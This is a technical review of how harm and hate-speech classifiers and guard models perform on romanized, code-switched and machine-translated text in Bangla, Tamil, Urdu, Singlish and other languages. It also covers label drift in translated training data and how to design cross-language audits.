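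Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, collected 21,139 sentences in English, Hindi and a romanized mix of the two. They gave mBERT, an older multilingual model, an English sentence and had it pick the matching one from eleven candidates. It chose correctly 72.3% of the time when the candidates were in Hindi and 55.7% when they were mixed. The models they examined also gave more weight to the English words in a mixed sentence. In *Mera landlord gadha hai*, that would favour "landlord" over the insult *gadha* ("donkey"). Training the models to give all three versions of a sentence similar representations improved their detection of hate speech in mixed text.

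These problems would matter less if training data contained plenty of romanized and code-switched text. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, attributes models' weakness on code-switched text primarily to how poorly their training data represents it.

### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

BanglaShield is both a benchmark and a classifier. To build the benchmark, Kabir and colleagues gathered 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources and sorted them into four levels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. A translation model romanized each prompt, and a separate procedure replaced some of its words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Each prompt therefore has three versions that share the same label.

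In October 2026, they tested six language models and three guard models on 2,049 of the prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each system classified as safe.

| System | Bangla script | Code-switched | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
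| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| Average of the six language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

The 47.0% is hard to interpret on its own. Kabir and colleagues derived the labels from the categories in the original datasets and did not check individual prompts. For example, their rules label every prompt in one dataset's "mental health" category harmful, regardless of its content. The language models received only the names of the four levels, so some of their "mistakes" may be reasonable readings of a vague instruction.

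The rise to 63.4% is much better evidence, because each prompt keeps its label in all three forms, so a doubtful label counts against a model equally in each. Command A+ accounts for part of the rise, but without it the average still goes from 46.6% to 58.6%. The figure also rose for TigerLLM, which specializes in Bangla. It barely changed for Gemma 4, which shows that a large rise is avoidable.

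Each model labelled each version only once, so the experiment can't measure how often a model would change its label on identical text. But random variation should push labels in both directions, and most of these shifts went mainly in one. Romanization turned 12.7% of Command A+'s labels from right to wrong and 0.7% from wrong to right. For Gemma 4 the figures were 3.1% and 2.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant under McNemar's test.

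A more serious weakness is that nobody checked the romanized prompts by hand. If the translation model spelled words in ways that no Bangla speaker would, the results exaggerate how badly these systems handle ordinary romanized Bangla.

The models' answers suggest that romanization caused a different problem in each model. Command A+ seems not to have understood many of the romanized prompts. It complied with fewer harmful and severe requests (17.8%, down from 32.0%), but it also answered fewer of the merely offensive prompts appropriately (25.2%, down from 71.0%). GPT-4.1 mini complied with more harmful and severe requests (53.0%, up from 44.2%), evidently because it understood many of them and was less cautious. More romanized text in general training might help Command A+, while GPT-4.1 mini may need safety training on romanized text.

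### Why Llama Guard 3 missed fewer prompts

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts after romanization. Kabir and colleagues report that PolyGuard's data contains no Bangla and IndicGuard's contains Bangla but not in romanized form, so neither model had examples connecting romanized Bangla with harm. PolyGuard's ability in Bangla script probably comes from the general language model it is built on.

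Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer unsafe prompts because it flagged more safe and unsafe prompts alike. It caught 48.2% of unsafe prompts, up from 42.7%, but its false alarm rate on safe prompts rose much more, from 1.0% to 19.8%. Its overall accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.1%.

Llama Guard 3 may have treated the romanized script itself as a sign of harm, a risk that *HaloGuard 1.0* raises. Another possible explanation is the test set's use of templates. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are customer complaints that Kabir and colleagues generated from product reviews using ten templates. If the romanized wording of one or two templates happened to trigger Llama Guard 3, those templates could have produced most of the roughly 138 false alarms.

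### What the BanglaShield classifier learned

Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 7,172 other prompts from the same sources, each in all three forms. The classifier has 237 million parameters, compared with 31 billion for Gemma 4. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the four levels, was 87.8 in Bangla script, 88.3 on code-switched text and 84.4 on romanized text. The best language model scored 43.9 in Bangla script. The classifier passed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form.

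These results are less impressive than they look, because a prompt's label can often be guessed from its source. All the product complaints are safe, and three of the other five sources (XSafety, MultiJail and BanglaSafe) contribute no safe prompts to the test. A program that recognized complaints and called everything else unsafe would therefore catch every unsafe prompt and mislabel only 122 safe ones.

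The second column below shows the accuracy of always choosing a source's most common label. The other columns show the accuracy of the trained classifier and the average accuracy of the six language models.

| Source | Most common label | Classifier, Bangla script | Classifier, romanized | Language models, Bangla script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product complaints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BanglaSafe | 81% | 84.3% | 86.1% | 9.0% |
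| XSafety | 54% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 18.2% |
| MultiJail | 54% | 79.4% | 76.2% | 24.1% |
| LinguaSafe | 42% | 78.3% | 72.8% | 36.4% |
| IndicSafe | 34% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 51.8% |

Guessing each label from the prompt's source alone would be right 63.4% of the time across the whole test. The most accurate language model was right 52.4% of the time in Bangla script. On BanglaSafe, whose prompts come from Bangladeshi court records and news reports, answering "severe" every time would do almost as well as the classifier, whose success there Kabir and colleagues highlight.

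The classifier learned more than which source each prompt came from. On XSafety, MultiJail, LinguaSafe and IndicSafe, it did much better than always guessing the most common label. Its F1 score for safe prompts also implies that it recognized about 105 of the 122 that weren't complaints. Some of its advantage over the language models on XSafety probably comes from learning the rules that turned the dataset's categories into labels, which the language models never received. Training on five sources and testing on the sixth would show how much of its skill carries over to prompts from a new source.

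Another experiment with the same classifier gives the clearest evidence about the effect of script. When Kabir and colleagues trained it only on Bangla script, it scored 87.2 in that script and 39.4 on romanized text. A version trained only on romanized text scored 80.2 on such text and 44.7 in Bangla script. The prompts and labels were the same, so most of what each version learned, including any shortcuts, did not transfer to the other script. Training on all three forms raised the romanized score to 84.4 without lowering the score in Bangla script.

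That is a good reason to include romanized text in training, but the 84.4 figure may overstate performance on real messages. The same translation model romanized both the training and test prompts, so the classifier had been trained on that model's typical spellings, and people's spelling varies far more.

### Replacing words and switching languages

The code-switched prompts in BanglaShield are quite unlike the way people mix languages. Kabir and colleagues translated each prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, used software to match words between the two versions, and replaced about 40% of the Bangla words with their matches. They kept the original word order, even if the result was ungrammatical.

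In their own example of a safe prompt, the original asks how to request help from a seller, but the mixed version has the English word "for" where the Bangla word for "help" should be. A similar error in an unsafe prompt could remove the harmful part of the request, and a system would then be right to pass it. Cases like this could account for some of the small average rise from 47.0% to 49.1%.

The remaining Bangla words also stay in Bangla script. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, observe that speakers of Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu often romanize their own language when they mix it with English. The 49.1% is therefore weak evidence of how the six models would handle such messages, which mix languages and also change the script, the change that caused most of the trouble.

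Winata and colleagues had language models mix English with twelve other languages in four ways, and asked native speakers to rate the results for naturalness. Speakers preferred sentences that inserted English into the other language's grammar. The models they tested answered mixed questions slightly better when the grammar was English, with an average F1 of 14.9 against 14.4 (and 16.9 for unmixed English). The gap is small and comes from factual questions, but it suggests that tests built on English sentences may be a little easier than natural mixed text. The quality of synthetic mixed text also varies, and Sheth and colleagues cite human evaluations that found only 60–65% of it acceptable.

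### More reviews and false alarms in Tamil–English

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) found nearly the opposite of what BanglaShield might suggest, which is that unfamiliar text always slips through. They trained mBERT on English hate speech and tested it on 3,017 texts in English, in automatically generated Tamil–English and in Tamil. Their system allowed texts with a hate score below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80, and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

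| Outcome | English | Tamil–English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All texts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

The system reached different decisions on the English and Tamil–English versions of 26.6% of texts. This figure counts changes among three possible decisions, so it isn't comparable with flip rates for two labels. Probably none of the changes come from variation between runs, since a classifier of this kind normally gives identical text the same score every time.

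The two studies' findings are compatible because the systems have different defaults for uncertain text. Scores for unfamiliar text tended to fall between the two thresholds, where the Tamil–English system sends text to a human reviewer. The language models in BanglaShield had no such option, and their most common answer was "safe", even for text in Bangla script. Uncertainty could therefore lead to extra reviews in the Tamil–English system and missed harm by the BanglaShield models.

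One of the false alarms also suggests how mixing misleads a classifier. The English sentence "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" went to review, while its mixed version, *Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa*, was flagged as hate. The mixed version keeps "Muslim" and "problem" in English but expresses the negation with the Tamil word *illa*. A classifier that relies on the English words, as Mazumder and colleagues' models did, could easily take the sentence to mean the opposite. This is a single example, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the mixed texts they generated, so the rates may not hold for messier writing.

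### Romanized Urdu that looked stable

The Urdu study compared models' labels for posts with their labels for English translations of those posts. Every model's labels flipped least often on the romanized and mixed datasets. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Latin letters narrow the gap because romanized Urdu shares more vocabulary and tokens with English. They present this as a tentative finding, and it doesn't contradict BanglaShield.

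The study does not compare the same post in two scripts. Its romanized posts come from one dataset, its mixed posts from another, and its posts in Urdu script from three more, so subject matter rather than script could explain the difference. The mixed dataset was built for research on emotions, and the researchers later converted its labels into harm categories. Many of its posts may be far from the borderline of hate, which would make flips rare in any script.

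Models can have a low flip rate and still miss harm. A model that misreads a romanized insult while translating it could label both versions normal, which BanglaShield would count as a miss.

### Singlish and Arabic in Latin letters

Other studies test text that people originally wrote in mixed or romanized form. This avoids artificial mixing, but leaves no second version of each text to compare, so a low score may reflect the topic or the labels instead of the form.

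In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 moderation systems on 1,341 Singlish prompts, some from online forums and others generated to fool such systems. They also tested translations of the prompts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard, a guard model with an average F1 of 86.1 on English benchmarks, averaged 47.3 across the four languages. It scored 78.9 on Singlish, and the drop came mainly from Malay (39.0) and Tamil (2.3).

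A high F1 score is also easy to get here, because 76.6% of the prompts are unsafe. A system that flagged every prompt would score about 87, higher than any of the 13 systems scored on Singlish. These scores therefore reveal little about false alarms, which Chua and colleagues rightly consider a serious problem for Singlish speakers.

Tan and colleagues found that training on Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for training on public English datasets. Much of their testing used Singaporean material, which gave the local comments an advantage. The final training set also contains far more local comments (20,333) than public English texts (3,776), so quantity may explain some of the gap if the comparison used the same collections.

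The evidence on Arabic in Latin letters is older and more limited. *Sexism detection* (2021), which introduced a collection of Algerian posts, warned that classifying such text without first converting it to Arabic script could give wrong results. In *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language*, Boucherit and Abainia (2022) labelled more than 8,700 Facebook comments, some in Arabic script and some in Latin, and trained several classifiers on them. They called the results acceptable but in need of improvement. Because each comment appears in only one script, their collection can't be used to test whether changing the script changes the label.

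### Whether mixing languages changes the tone

Readers can use mixed language to judge how a remark is meant. Chua and colleagues' human annotators recognized the Singlish phrase "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) as a common way of expressing frustration, but most of the moderation systems flagged it as self-harm. In standard English, "I'm going to jump in front of a train" could sound like a real threat of suicide, so a moderator might be right to treat the two versions differently.

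Local words can also carry contempt that their neutral equivalents lack. The labelling instructions in *LionGuard* (2024) include a glossary of Singaporean slang in which *tiong* refers to people from China and "may be" derogatory. Singlish as a whole may sound friendly between Singaporeans but mocking when an outsider imitates it.

The studies that pair mixed text with an original don't measure whether mixing changes the tone. Kabir and colleagues copied each label without checking the mixed version. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues inspected 500 mixed texts and removed those whose meaning or label had changed, but the rest kept their English labels. Tone can matter for hate speech, so some of the changed decisions in the Tamil–English test could be correct.

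## Translated training data and the labels copied onto it

Most of PolyGuard's training examples are machine translations with labels copied from the English originals, and there are far too many for a team to check by hand. If the translation system turned some insults into civil remarks, or the reverse, PolyGuard was trained on those mislabeled examples too.

### Where a label comes loose

Developers usually discard translations that look broken before attaching the English labels. Filters like the Qwen3Guard developers' scan for mixed languages catch garbled text, but they don't measure whether a translation is as harmful as its source.

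Language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful texts. In *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, a separate project from BanglaShield, Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English tweets into Bengali and Greek. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 refused some of the tweets, the same ones in both languages. Most of these were sexual, aggressive, gory or about drugs. In a collection of tweets about depression, about 60% of the refusals came from the most severe category, which made up a quarter of the sample. A developer who drops refusals therefore loses some of the most serious examples, and one who doesn't notice them ends up with refusal messages labelled "severe" in the translated data.

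Refusals are fairly easy to fix. When Bell and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further on ordinary translation examples, its refusal rate fell in all 17 languages they tested.

Softening is harder to detect. Ge and colleagues chose the model for their Singlish translations partly by back-translation. Each candidate model translated 20 sentences into the target language and back into Singlish, and software measured how similar the result was to the original. GPT-4o mini scored highest, with 80.5 out of 100 for Tamil, 80.1 for Malay and 77.1 for Chinese. Yet human raters scored its Tamil output lowest and found it too polite. The two tests used different sentences, but a developer who relied on back-translation would have had no reason to distrust the Tamil. Perhaps the model restored the rudeness when translating back, because it had learned how Singlish usually sounds.

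The human-approved examples in the prompt depended heavily on native speakers. For Malay, the annotators kept only two of the 20 machine translations and replaced the other 18 with human translations. Ge and colleagues measured similarity and tone, so their results don't show how many harm labels would have survived translation.

Machine translation can also add toxic wording. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) give examples from NLLB-200 in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. When the model translated "I'm a gangly child" into Catalan, it mistranslated "gangly" as a word that means "bastard". When it translated "I love being chubby" into French, it hallucinated an obscene word that corresponds to nothing in the English.

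Translation can make the same English word more offensive or less offensive. Kabir and colleagues discuss a tweet that uses "b!tch" playfully, mixing admiration with a mild insult. The literal Bengali translation was highly offensive. One of the Greek versions used "woman", which removed both the insult and the playfulness.

Some of these habits probably come from the translation systems' own training data. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced NLLB-200, describes a search for toxic words in the sentence pairs used to train such systems. Many pairs in a sample of those flagged for toxic words on only one side were bad matches. Usually the other sentence left out the toxic part, and sometimes it toned it down. A system trained on such pairs can learn to add or remove toxicity.

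The researchers removed pairs in which one side had several more toxic words than the other, along with other poor matches, and then retrained translation models for ten directions. Toxic words in the output became less common in five directions, stayed about as common in four and became more common in one. For English into Twi, a language of Ghana, the count barely changed, from 138 to 136.

### Depression and irony in Bengali and Greek

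The first studies of labels after translation looked at sentiment, and their results were mixed. Kabir and colleagues cite Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2016) and Memon and colleagues (2021) as finding that translated datasets lose only 2–3% on positive and negative labels. They also cite Salameh, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2015), who found that Arabic posts often lost their sentiment when translated into English.

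Kabir and colleagues suspected that finer, more culturally sensitive labels would be less stable. They took about 1,150 English tweets from each of two collections, one labelled for four levels of depression and the other for irony. Like hate and toxicity labels, these labels depend on tone and degree. Six systems translated the tweets: Google Translate, a small version of NLLB-200, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. The table gives the average share of depression labels that stayed the same, calculated from the paper's results for the six systems.

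| Label of the English tweet | Same label in Bengali | Same label in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Not depressed | 49% | 48% |
| Mild | 52% | 51% |
| Moderate | 58% | 59% |
| Severe | 85% | 85% |

About two in five tweets changed label, but the overall mix of labels changed much less. The researchers measured the change in the mix with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and got values below 0.08. Their conclusion that the distribution stayed largely intact is a little generous, because a shift from 25% at each of the four levels to 15%, 22%, 28% and 35% would give a KL divergence of only about 0.05.

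Kabir and colleagues also conclude that translation makes tweets seem more severe. Their experiment can't establish this, because different labellers judged the two versions. The English tweets kept the labels from their original datasets. Three language models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and DeepSeek V3) labelled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers settled unclear cases and checked a tenth of the data. The paper doesn't report relabelling the English tweets the same way, so the changes in labels include an unknown amount of ordinary disagreement between the original annotators and the three models.

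That disagreement may account for much of the result. Averaged over the four levels, between 58% and 63% of labels survived for every system in both languages. If bad translation were the main cause, Claude Sonnet 4 should have preserved noticeably more labels than a small translation model, but it didn't. In the irony collection, at most 4% of the "other irony" labels survived. The labelling models probably hardly ever assign that category in any language, since it seems unlikely that six translators would all destroy the same kind of irony.

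The paper's comparison with product reviews has the same problem. Kabir and colleagues chose reviews as a culturally neutral subject and found that about 90% or more of positive and negative labels survived, which they take as evidence that label drift is mostly cultural. But neutral labels survived only 40–48% of the time, less often than labels for mild depression. "Neutral" meant the reviewer gave three stars, and someone reading the English review might not guess the rating either.

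Comparisons between two translations of the same tweet are more trustworthy, because the same models labelled both. To draw on the four language models' cultural knowledge, the researchers had them translate the tweets a second time, from the perspective of a married, educated man in the target country. The share of "severe" labels that survived was lower in these versions for all four models in both languages, by up to 7.7 percentage points. Native speakers' comments suggest this was because the new versions sometimes replaced "suicide" with "dark thoughts". They also exaggerated at times, as when "I feel uneasy" became "this is driving me crazy".

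Irony labels survived somewhat more often in Greek than in Bengali. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to Greek culture being closer to English-speaking cultures, though the labelling models may just be better at Greek.

### A stable total with 440 wrong labels

A translated dataset can have about the same share of harmful texts as the original even when many of its copied labels are wrong. Developers sometimes compare the two shares for reassurance, but a match is weak evidence that the labels are still correct. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 English texts are harmful, and translation removes the harm from 10% of these and adds harm to 3% of the other 8,000. The harmful share rises only from 20% to 20.4%, but 440 of the copied labels are now wrong.

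| Label copied from English | Translation is harmful | Translation is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,800 | 200 |
| Harmless | 240 | 7,760 |

The number of harmful texts rises from 2,000 to 2,040, so prevalence rises only from 20% to 20.4%. The change is small because errors in one direction nearly cancel those in the other, but 440 of the copied labels are wrong.

If this dataset were used as a benchmark, a classifier that labelled every translation correctly would score 95.6% accuracy. It would appear to miss 10% of the harmful texts, and nearly 12% of its flags would count as false alarms. A classifier that had learned the translator's errors could score higher. A check of 50 random translations, the number that PolyGuard's annotators labelled in each language, would find about two wrong labels on average, and one time in ten it would find none.

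Scattered errors of this size may do little damage in training. Nine in ten texts labelled "harmful" would still be harmful, which is enough for a classifier to learn the difference. Repeating the same error does more damage. If a translator regularly turns a neutral English word into a slur, the classifier will learn from the copied labels that the slur is harmless.

### Counting the toxicity that translation adds

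Machine translation researchers have concentrated on counting added toxicity (the 240 in the example) and mostly leave aside deleted toxicity (the 200). Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, justify this by saying that users of translation mind additions more. That reason doesn't apply to a training set, where labelling a harmless sentence "harmful" is as wrong as labelling a harmful one "harmless".

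The 2022 figures are based on lists of toxic terms that translators compiled in 200 languages for *No Language Left Behind*. A translation counted as potentially toxic if it contained a listed term. The test sentences, about 1,000 from Wikipedia and related sites, contained almost no toxicity, but NLLB-200 added a listed term to 0.80% of translations out of English and 0.27% of translations into English. *No Language Left Behind* leaves open whether this gap reflects the model or oversensitive lists.

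The lists ranged from 36 entries to 6,078. In a test on labelled comments, the English list caught 71% of the toxic ones, but the lists for other languages caught only 23% on average, even counting only languages with reasonably good translations. The non-English comments were machine translations of the English ones, with the labels copied across, so some of the "missed" comments may not have been toxic after translation, as the paper acknowledges.

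Costa-jussà and colleagues chose sentences more likely to gain toxic terms in translation. They used NLLB-200 to translate HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 template-built English sentences such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. None of the English sentences contained a term on the toxicity lists. The share of translated sentences with a listed term ranged from 0% to 5% across languages, and was below 1% in all but 13. The range stops at 5% partly because the researchers had excluded languages above that level, judging their lists faulty.

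Native speakers then reviewed the flagged translations in eight languages or written forms. All the flags in Catalan and Spanish were correct, and fewer than 1% were wrong in French and Basque. But 29 of the 49 flags in simplified Chinese were false alarms, as were 36% of those in Western Persian. The reviewers also read samples of unflagged translations, but they looked only for variants of words already on the lists, so the rate of other toxicity that the lists missed is unknown.

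Average rates of toxic mistranslation were low, but terms about sexual orientation had the highest rates apart from nonsense words, which matters for hate speech datasets. HolisticBias contains roughly 780 sentences for each term. For "queer", NLLB-200 produced a toxic mistranslation 374 times in Kinyarwanda, 218 times in French and 201 times in Basque, but only 24 times in Catalan. If someone translated harmless English sentences about queer people into Kinyarwanda and kept the labels, about half the translations could contain an insult labelled harmless, and a classifier trained on them could learn to treat that insult as acceptable.

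About 46% of the toxic words depended strongly on the source sentence, a sign of mistranslation, while the rest were more likely to be hallucinations. To detect toxic translations without word lists, Costa-jussà and colleagues flagged those in which a word depended little on the source and kept changing as the rest of the sentence changed. This rule flagged 11% of all translations and caught 22% of the toxic ones, which is better than chance but not good enough to replace reading the text.

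### Subtracting each language's average score

By 2026, the word lists had given way to a classifier. Alastruey and colleagues built one called OmniTOX, which accepts text in 1,600 languages, and used it to compare each translation with its source. Raw scores would be misleading, because the classifier may rate harmless text in one language as more toxic than harmless text in another. They therefore collected its scores on BOUQuET, a set of professionally written, non-toxic sentences in many languages, and subtracted each language's average:

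added toxicity = (translation's score − average for its language) − (source's score − average for its language)

The scores are log-odds, so they can be negative. Suppose harmless sentences average −4.0 in English and −2.5 in Hindi, and an English sentence scores −3.8 while its Hindi translation scores −2.2. The raw score rises by 1.6, but the English sentence is only 0.2 above the average for its language and the Hindi translation 0.3 above, so the corrected rise is 0.1.

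*No Language Left Behind* had used a cruder version of the same idea. When comparing training collections, the researchers subtracted the share of terms in each language's Bible that matched their toxicity lists, assuming that the Bible is about equally toxic in every language.

The correction assumes that the reference sentences are equally harmless in every language, which is reasonable for BOUQuET. It also assumes that the classifier's bias shifts all texts in a language by the same amount, which is more doubtful. For example, insults might score +3.0 in English, 7 points above the harmless average, while a classifier that works poorly in Igbo scores Igbo insults at +0.5, only 3 points above the Igbo average of −2.5. A faithful translation of an English insult into Igbo would then register as a loss of 4 points, and a translator that added an insult would look better than it should. Subtracting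 an average can't correct for the smaller gap between harmful and harmless scores in Igbo.

Alastruey and colleagues tested NLLB-200, Google's Gemma 3 27B and two translation models of their own on BOUQuET. At most 1.1% of translations counted as more toxic than their sources. But the researchers had set the threshold for added toxicity so that about 5% of harmless pairs would exceed it, then required a minimum toxicity score to remove trivial cases. A rate of 1% is therefore compatible with no added toxicity. They also acknowledge that BOUQuET may contain too little of the kind of text that triggers the problem.

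In this test, NLLB-200 added toxicity to 1.10% of translations into English and 0.07% of translations out of English. In the 2022 test, the rate was higher for translations out of English. The tests used different sentences and different versions of the model, but the reversal suggests that the detector strongly influences the result. Neither set of figures shows how often harm appears when the source texts are borderline or abusive, as they are in training data for harm classifiers. Costa-jussà and colleagues found toxic terms most often in translations of templates that express hatred, such as "I hate disabled parents".

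### Alternatives to training on translations

A developer with no labelled Hindi text can avoid training on translations by translating each Hindi message into English before classifying it, by training a multilingual model on labelled English text and hoping that what it learns carries over to Hindi, or by paying Hindi speakers to label texts.

The poor reputation of the second method, zero-shot transfer, in hate speech research comes largely from one paper. *Exposing the Limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) tested transfer between English, Italian and Spanish on hatred of women and immigrants. The models mistook common Italian and Spanish swearing for hate. Some everyday exclamations in both languages contain a word for a prostitute, and models trained without labelled examples in the target language classified them as attacks on women.

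Newer multilingual models transfer better. Alastruey and colleagues trained two otherwise identical toxicity classifiers, one on English and Spanish and the other on 30 languages, and tested both on all 30. They report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The two-language classifier averaged 0.821 and the 30-language classifier averaged 0.854, while MuTox, an older classifier, scored 0.798. Adding roughly 900 to 1,500 labelled examples in each of the other 28 languages therefore raised the average by only 0.033, though the score for the worst language rose by more, from 0.623 to 0.682.

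The kind of error Nozza found can have little effect on an average, because swearing that isn't hateful may be a small part of a test set. The researchers warn that their English and Spanish data, about 40% of the total, may bias the classifier towards Western norms.

The best current evidence on translating at test time comes from Bell and colleagues, who compared it with classifiers that read the original text. The table gives the best AUC for each approach in some of the languages they tested. The middle columns separate classifiers trained on the same dataset as the test from those trained on other data.

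| Language | Original text, same dataset | Original text, other data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Tamil | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, but four of those wins are uninformative because both approaches scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, in Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew. When every system does worse than chance, the data may be at fault. For example, someone may have read the labels the wrong way round. Excluding these six languages strengthens the case for translation, which won in nine of the remaining ten and lost only in Arabic.

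The comparison is still somewhat biased towards translation. Bell and colleagues picked the best system for each language after seeing the results, and they had more combinations of translator and English classifier to choose from than classifiers for the original text. With a single classifier for both approaches, translation did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation outperformed classifiers trained on the same dataset in three of seven languages, including Amharic, where it scored 0.99 against 0.88. The Amharic result is surprising because the language had the least web text of any in the study and the translations came from the small Llama model. The benefit of translation generally grew with the amount of web text in a language and the quality of its translations, so the languages with the fewest labels tend to gain the least.

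Bell and colleagues also conclude that an ordinary English classifier is better than an automated judge for text translated from lower-resource languages. The classifier outperformed their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, in six of seven such languages. If those are the seven with the least web text, the evidence is weak, because six of them are the languages in which the classifiers did worse than guessing.

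None of their classifiers was trained on translated text, so the study doesn't show whether training on translations works better than translating at test time. The researchers cite Artetxe and colleagues (2023), who compared the two on other classification tasks and found translating at test time competitive if the translations were good enough. For harm labels, a more useful experiment would be to train one classifier on translations with copied labels and another on the same translations relabelled by native speakers, then test both on posts originally written in the target language.

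### Translations checked by German speakers

Relabelling every translation is expensive, but a German project found a way to check fewer of them. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* describes GAHD, a German hate speech dataset of 10,996 examples meant to fool classifiers. For one part of it, researchers ran English examples through Google Translate and had a German classifier label the results. They kept only the translations on which the classifier disagreed with the English label, and a German speaker then checked each one. The annotators' detailed guidelines included a reminder that the relevant groups and stereotypes in German-speaking countries might differ from those elsewhere.

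This produced 3,996 checked translations. Disagreements between a classifier and a copied label are worth an annotator's time because either the classifier is wrong and the example is valuable for training, or the label is wrong and important to fix. The method misses translations where the classifier and the copied label are wrong in the same way, but those never enter the dataset.

The annotators also had to decide what counts as German. Google Translate had left some English slurs untranslated, and the annotators accepted these sentences because German speakers use the slurs too. A filter for mixed languages would have removed these sentences.

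The translations were not good training data, even though their labels had been checked. The researchers took a classifier trained on existing German datasets and added 800 of these translations from GAHD to its training data. Its accuracy on implicit insults in the German version of HateCheck rose from 74.5% to 97.9%. But its accuracy on neutral statements that mention a protected group, such as Muslims or women, fell from 35.7% to 4.3%, meaning it labeled nearly all of them hateful. The researchers attribute the drop to the translations, about three quarters of which were hateful. When they drew the 800 examples from all four parts of GAHD instead, accuracy on neutral statements was 90.7%.

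The cost was moderate. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last part.

### When each option is justified

Training on translations with copied labels is easiest to defend for requests for dangerous information, where the main risks are refusals and garbled text, which automatic checks can often find. It is also reasonable for clear-cut hate if the translator is good in that language and native speakers have read a sample of both harmful and harmless texts. The sample should include plenty of harmless sentences about minorities, which are the most likely to be mistranslated into slurs. Training for consistent scores across versions won't repair a wrong label and may spread the error to versions with correct labels.

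If the translator is good but there is no labelled data in the language, translating at test time is the better choice for moderating ordinary posts. The developer can also switch to a better translator later without retraining anything, whereas an old translator's mistakes stay in a classifier trained on its translations. But the system must translate every message before checking it, and an insult that the translator softens will get through.

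Zero-shot transfer suits languages in which translation is poor but a multilingual model handles the text reasonably well. It is a stopgap, since even in the 2026 results the lowest score for any language was only 0.623. A zero-shot classifier could at least select texts for human review, as the German classifier did for GAHD.

For slurs, sarcasm, mild insults and anything else whose harm depends on tone, native speakers should relabel the translations or, better, label posts originally written in the target language. A developer who can afford only a few hundred native labels should put them in the test set, because otherwise the developer can't tell which of the cheaper methods is working.

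## How to audit a classifier across languages and forms of writing

A few hundred posts labeled by native speakers can show how often a classifier is wrong in Hindi, but not why. To find the cause, an audit has to compare results for the same post when only the reader changes, when only the wording changes, and when nothing changes.

### A crossed design

Suppose auditors want to compare English, Hindi in Devanagari, romanized Hindi and code-switched Hindi and English. They collect real posts, half in English and half in some form of Hindi, and produce every post in all four forms. Starting from both languages helps because a translator who softens everything will make Hindi look milder in one half of the test and English in the other.

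Two translators work on each post without seeing each other's version. They can be people or unrelated software systems, but bilingual people should correct any machine output. Mustafa and Wu describe a benchmark, LinguaSafe, whose builders added rewriting and human correction to machine translation, which cut translation errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. At a 71% error rate, an audit would mostly measure translation errors rather than the classifier's performance.

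Native readers of each form then label the posts in that form without seeing the other versions. Bilingual readers label an original and its translation at least two weeks apart. After labeling both, they see the two side by side and say whether the translation is milder, harsher or equally strong. Seeing both at the start, as PolyGuard's annotators did, would encourage matching labels.

Everyone also relabels some unchanged posts. Readers need a way to say that a text makes no sense. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" option for such cases during the multi-country test of automated judges.

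| Comparison | Reason for a flip that it isolates |
|---|---|
| One reader, or the classifier, labels an unchanged text twice | Repeat disagreement |
| One bilingual reader labels two independent translations of a post | The translator's wording |
| Native panels disagree about versions that bilingual readers find equally strong | The reader's standard |
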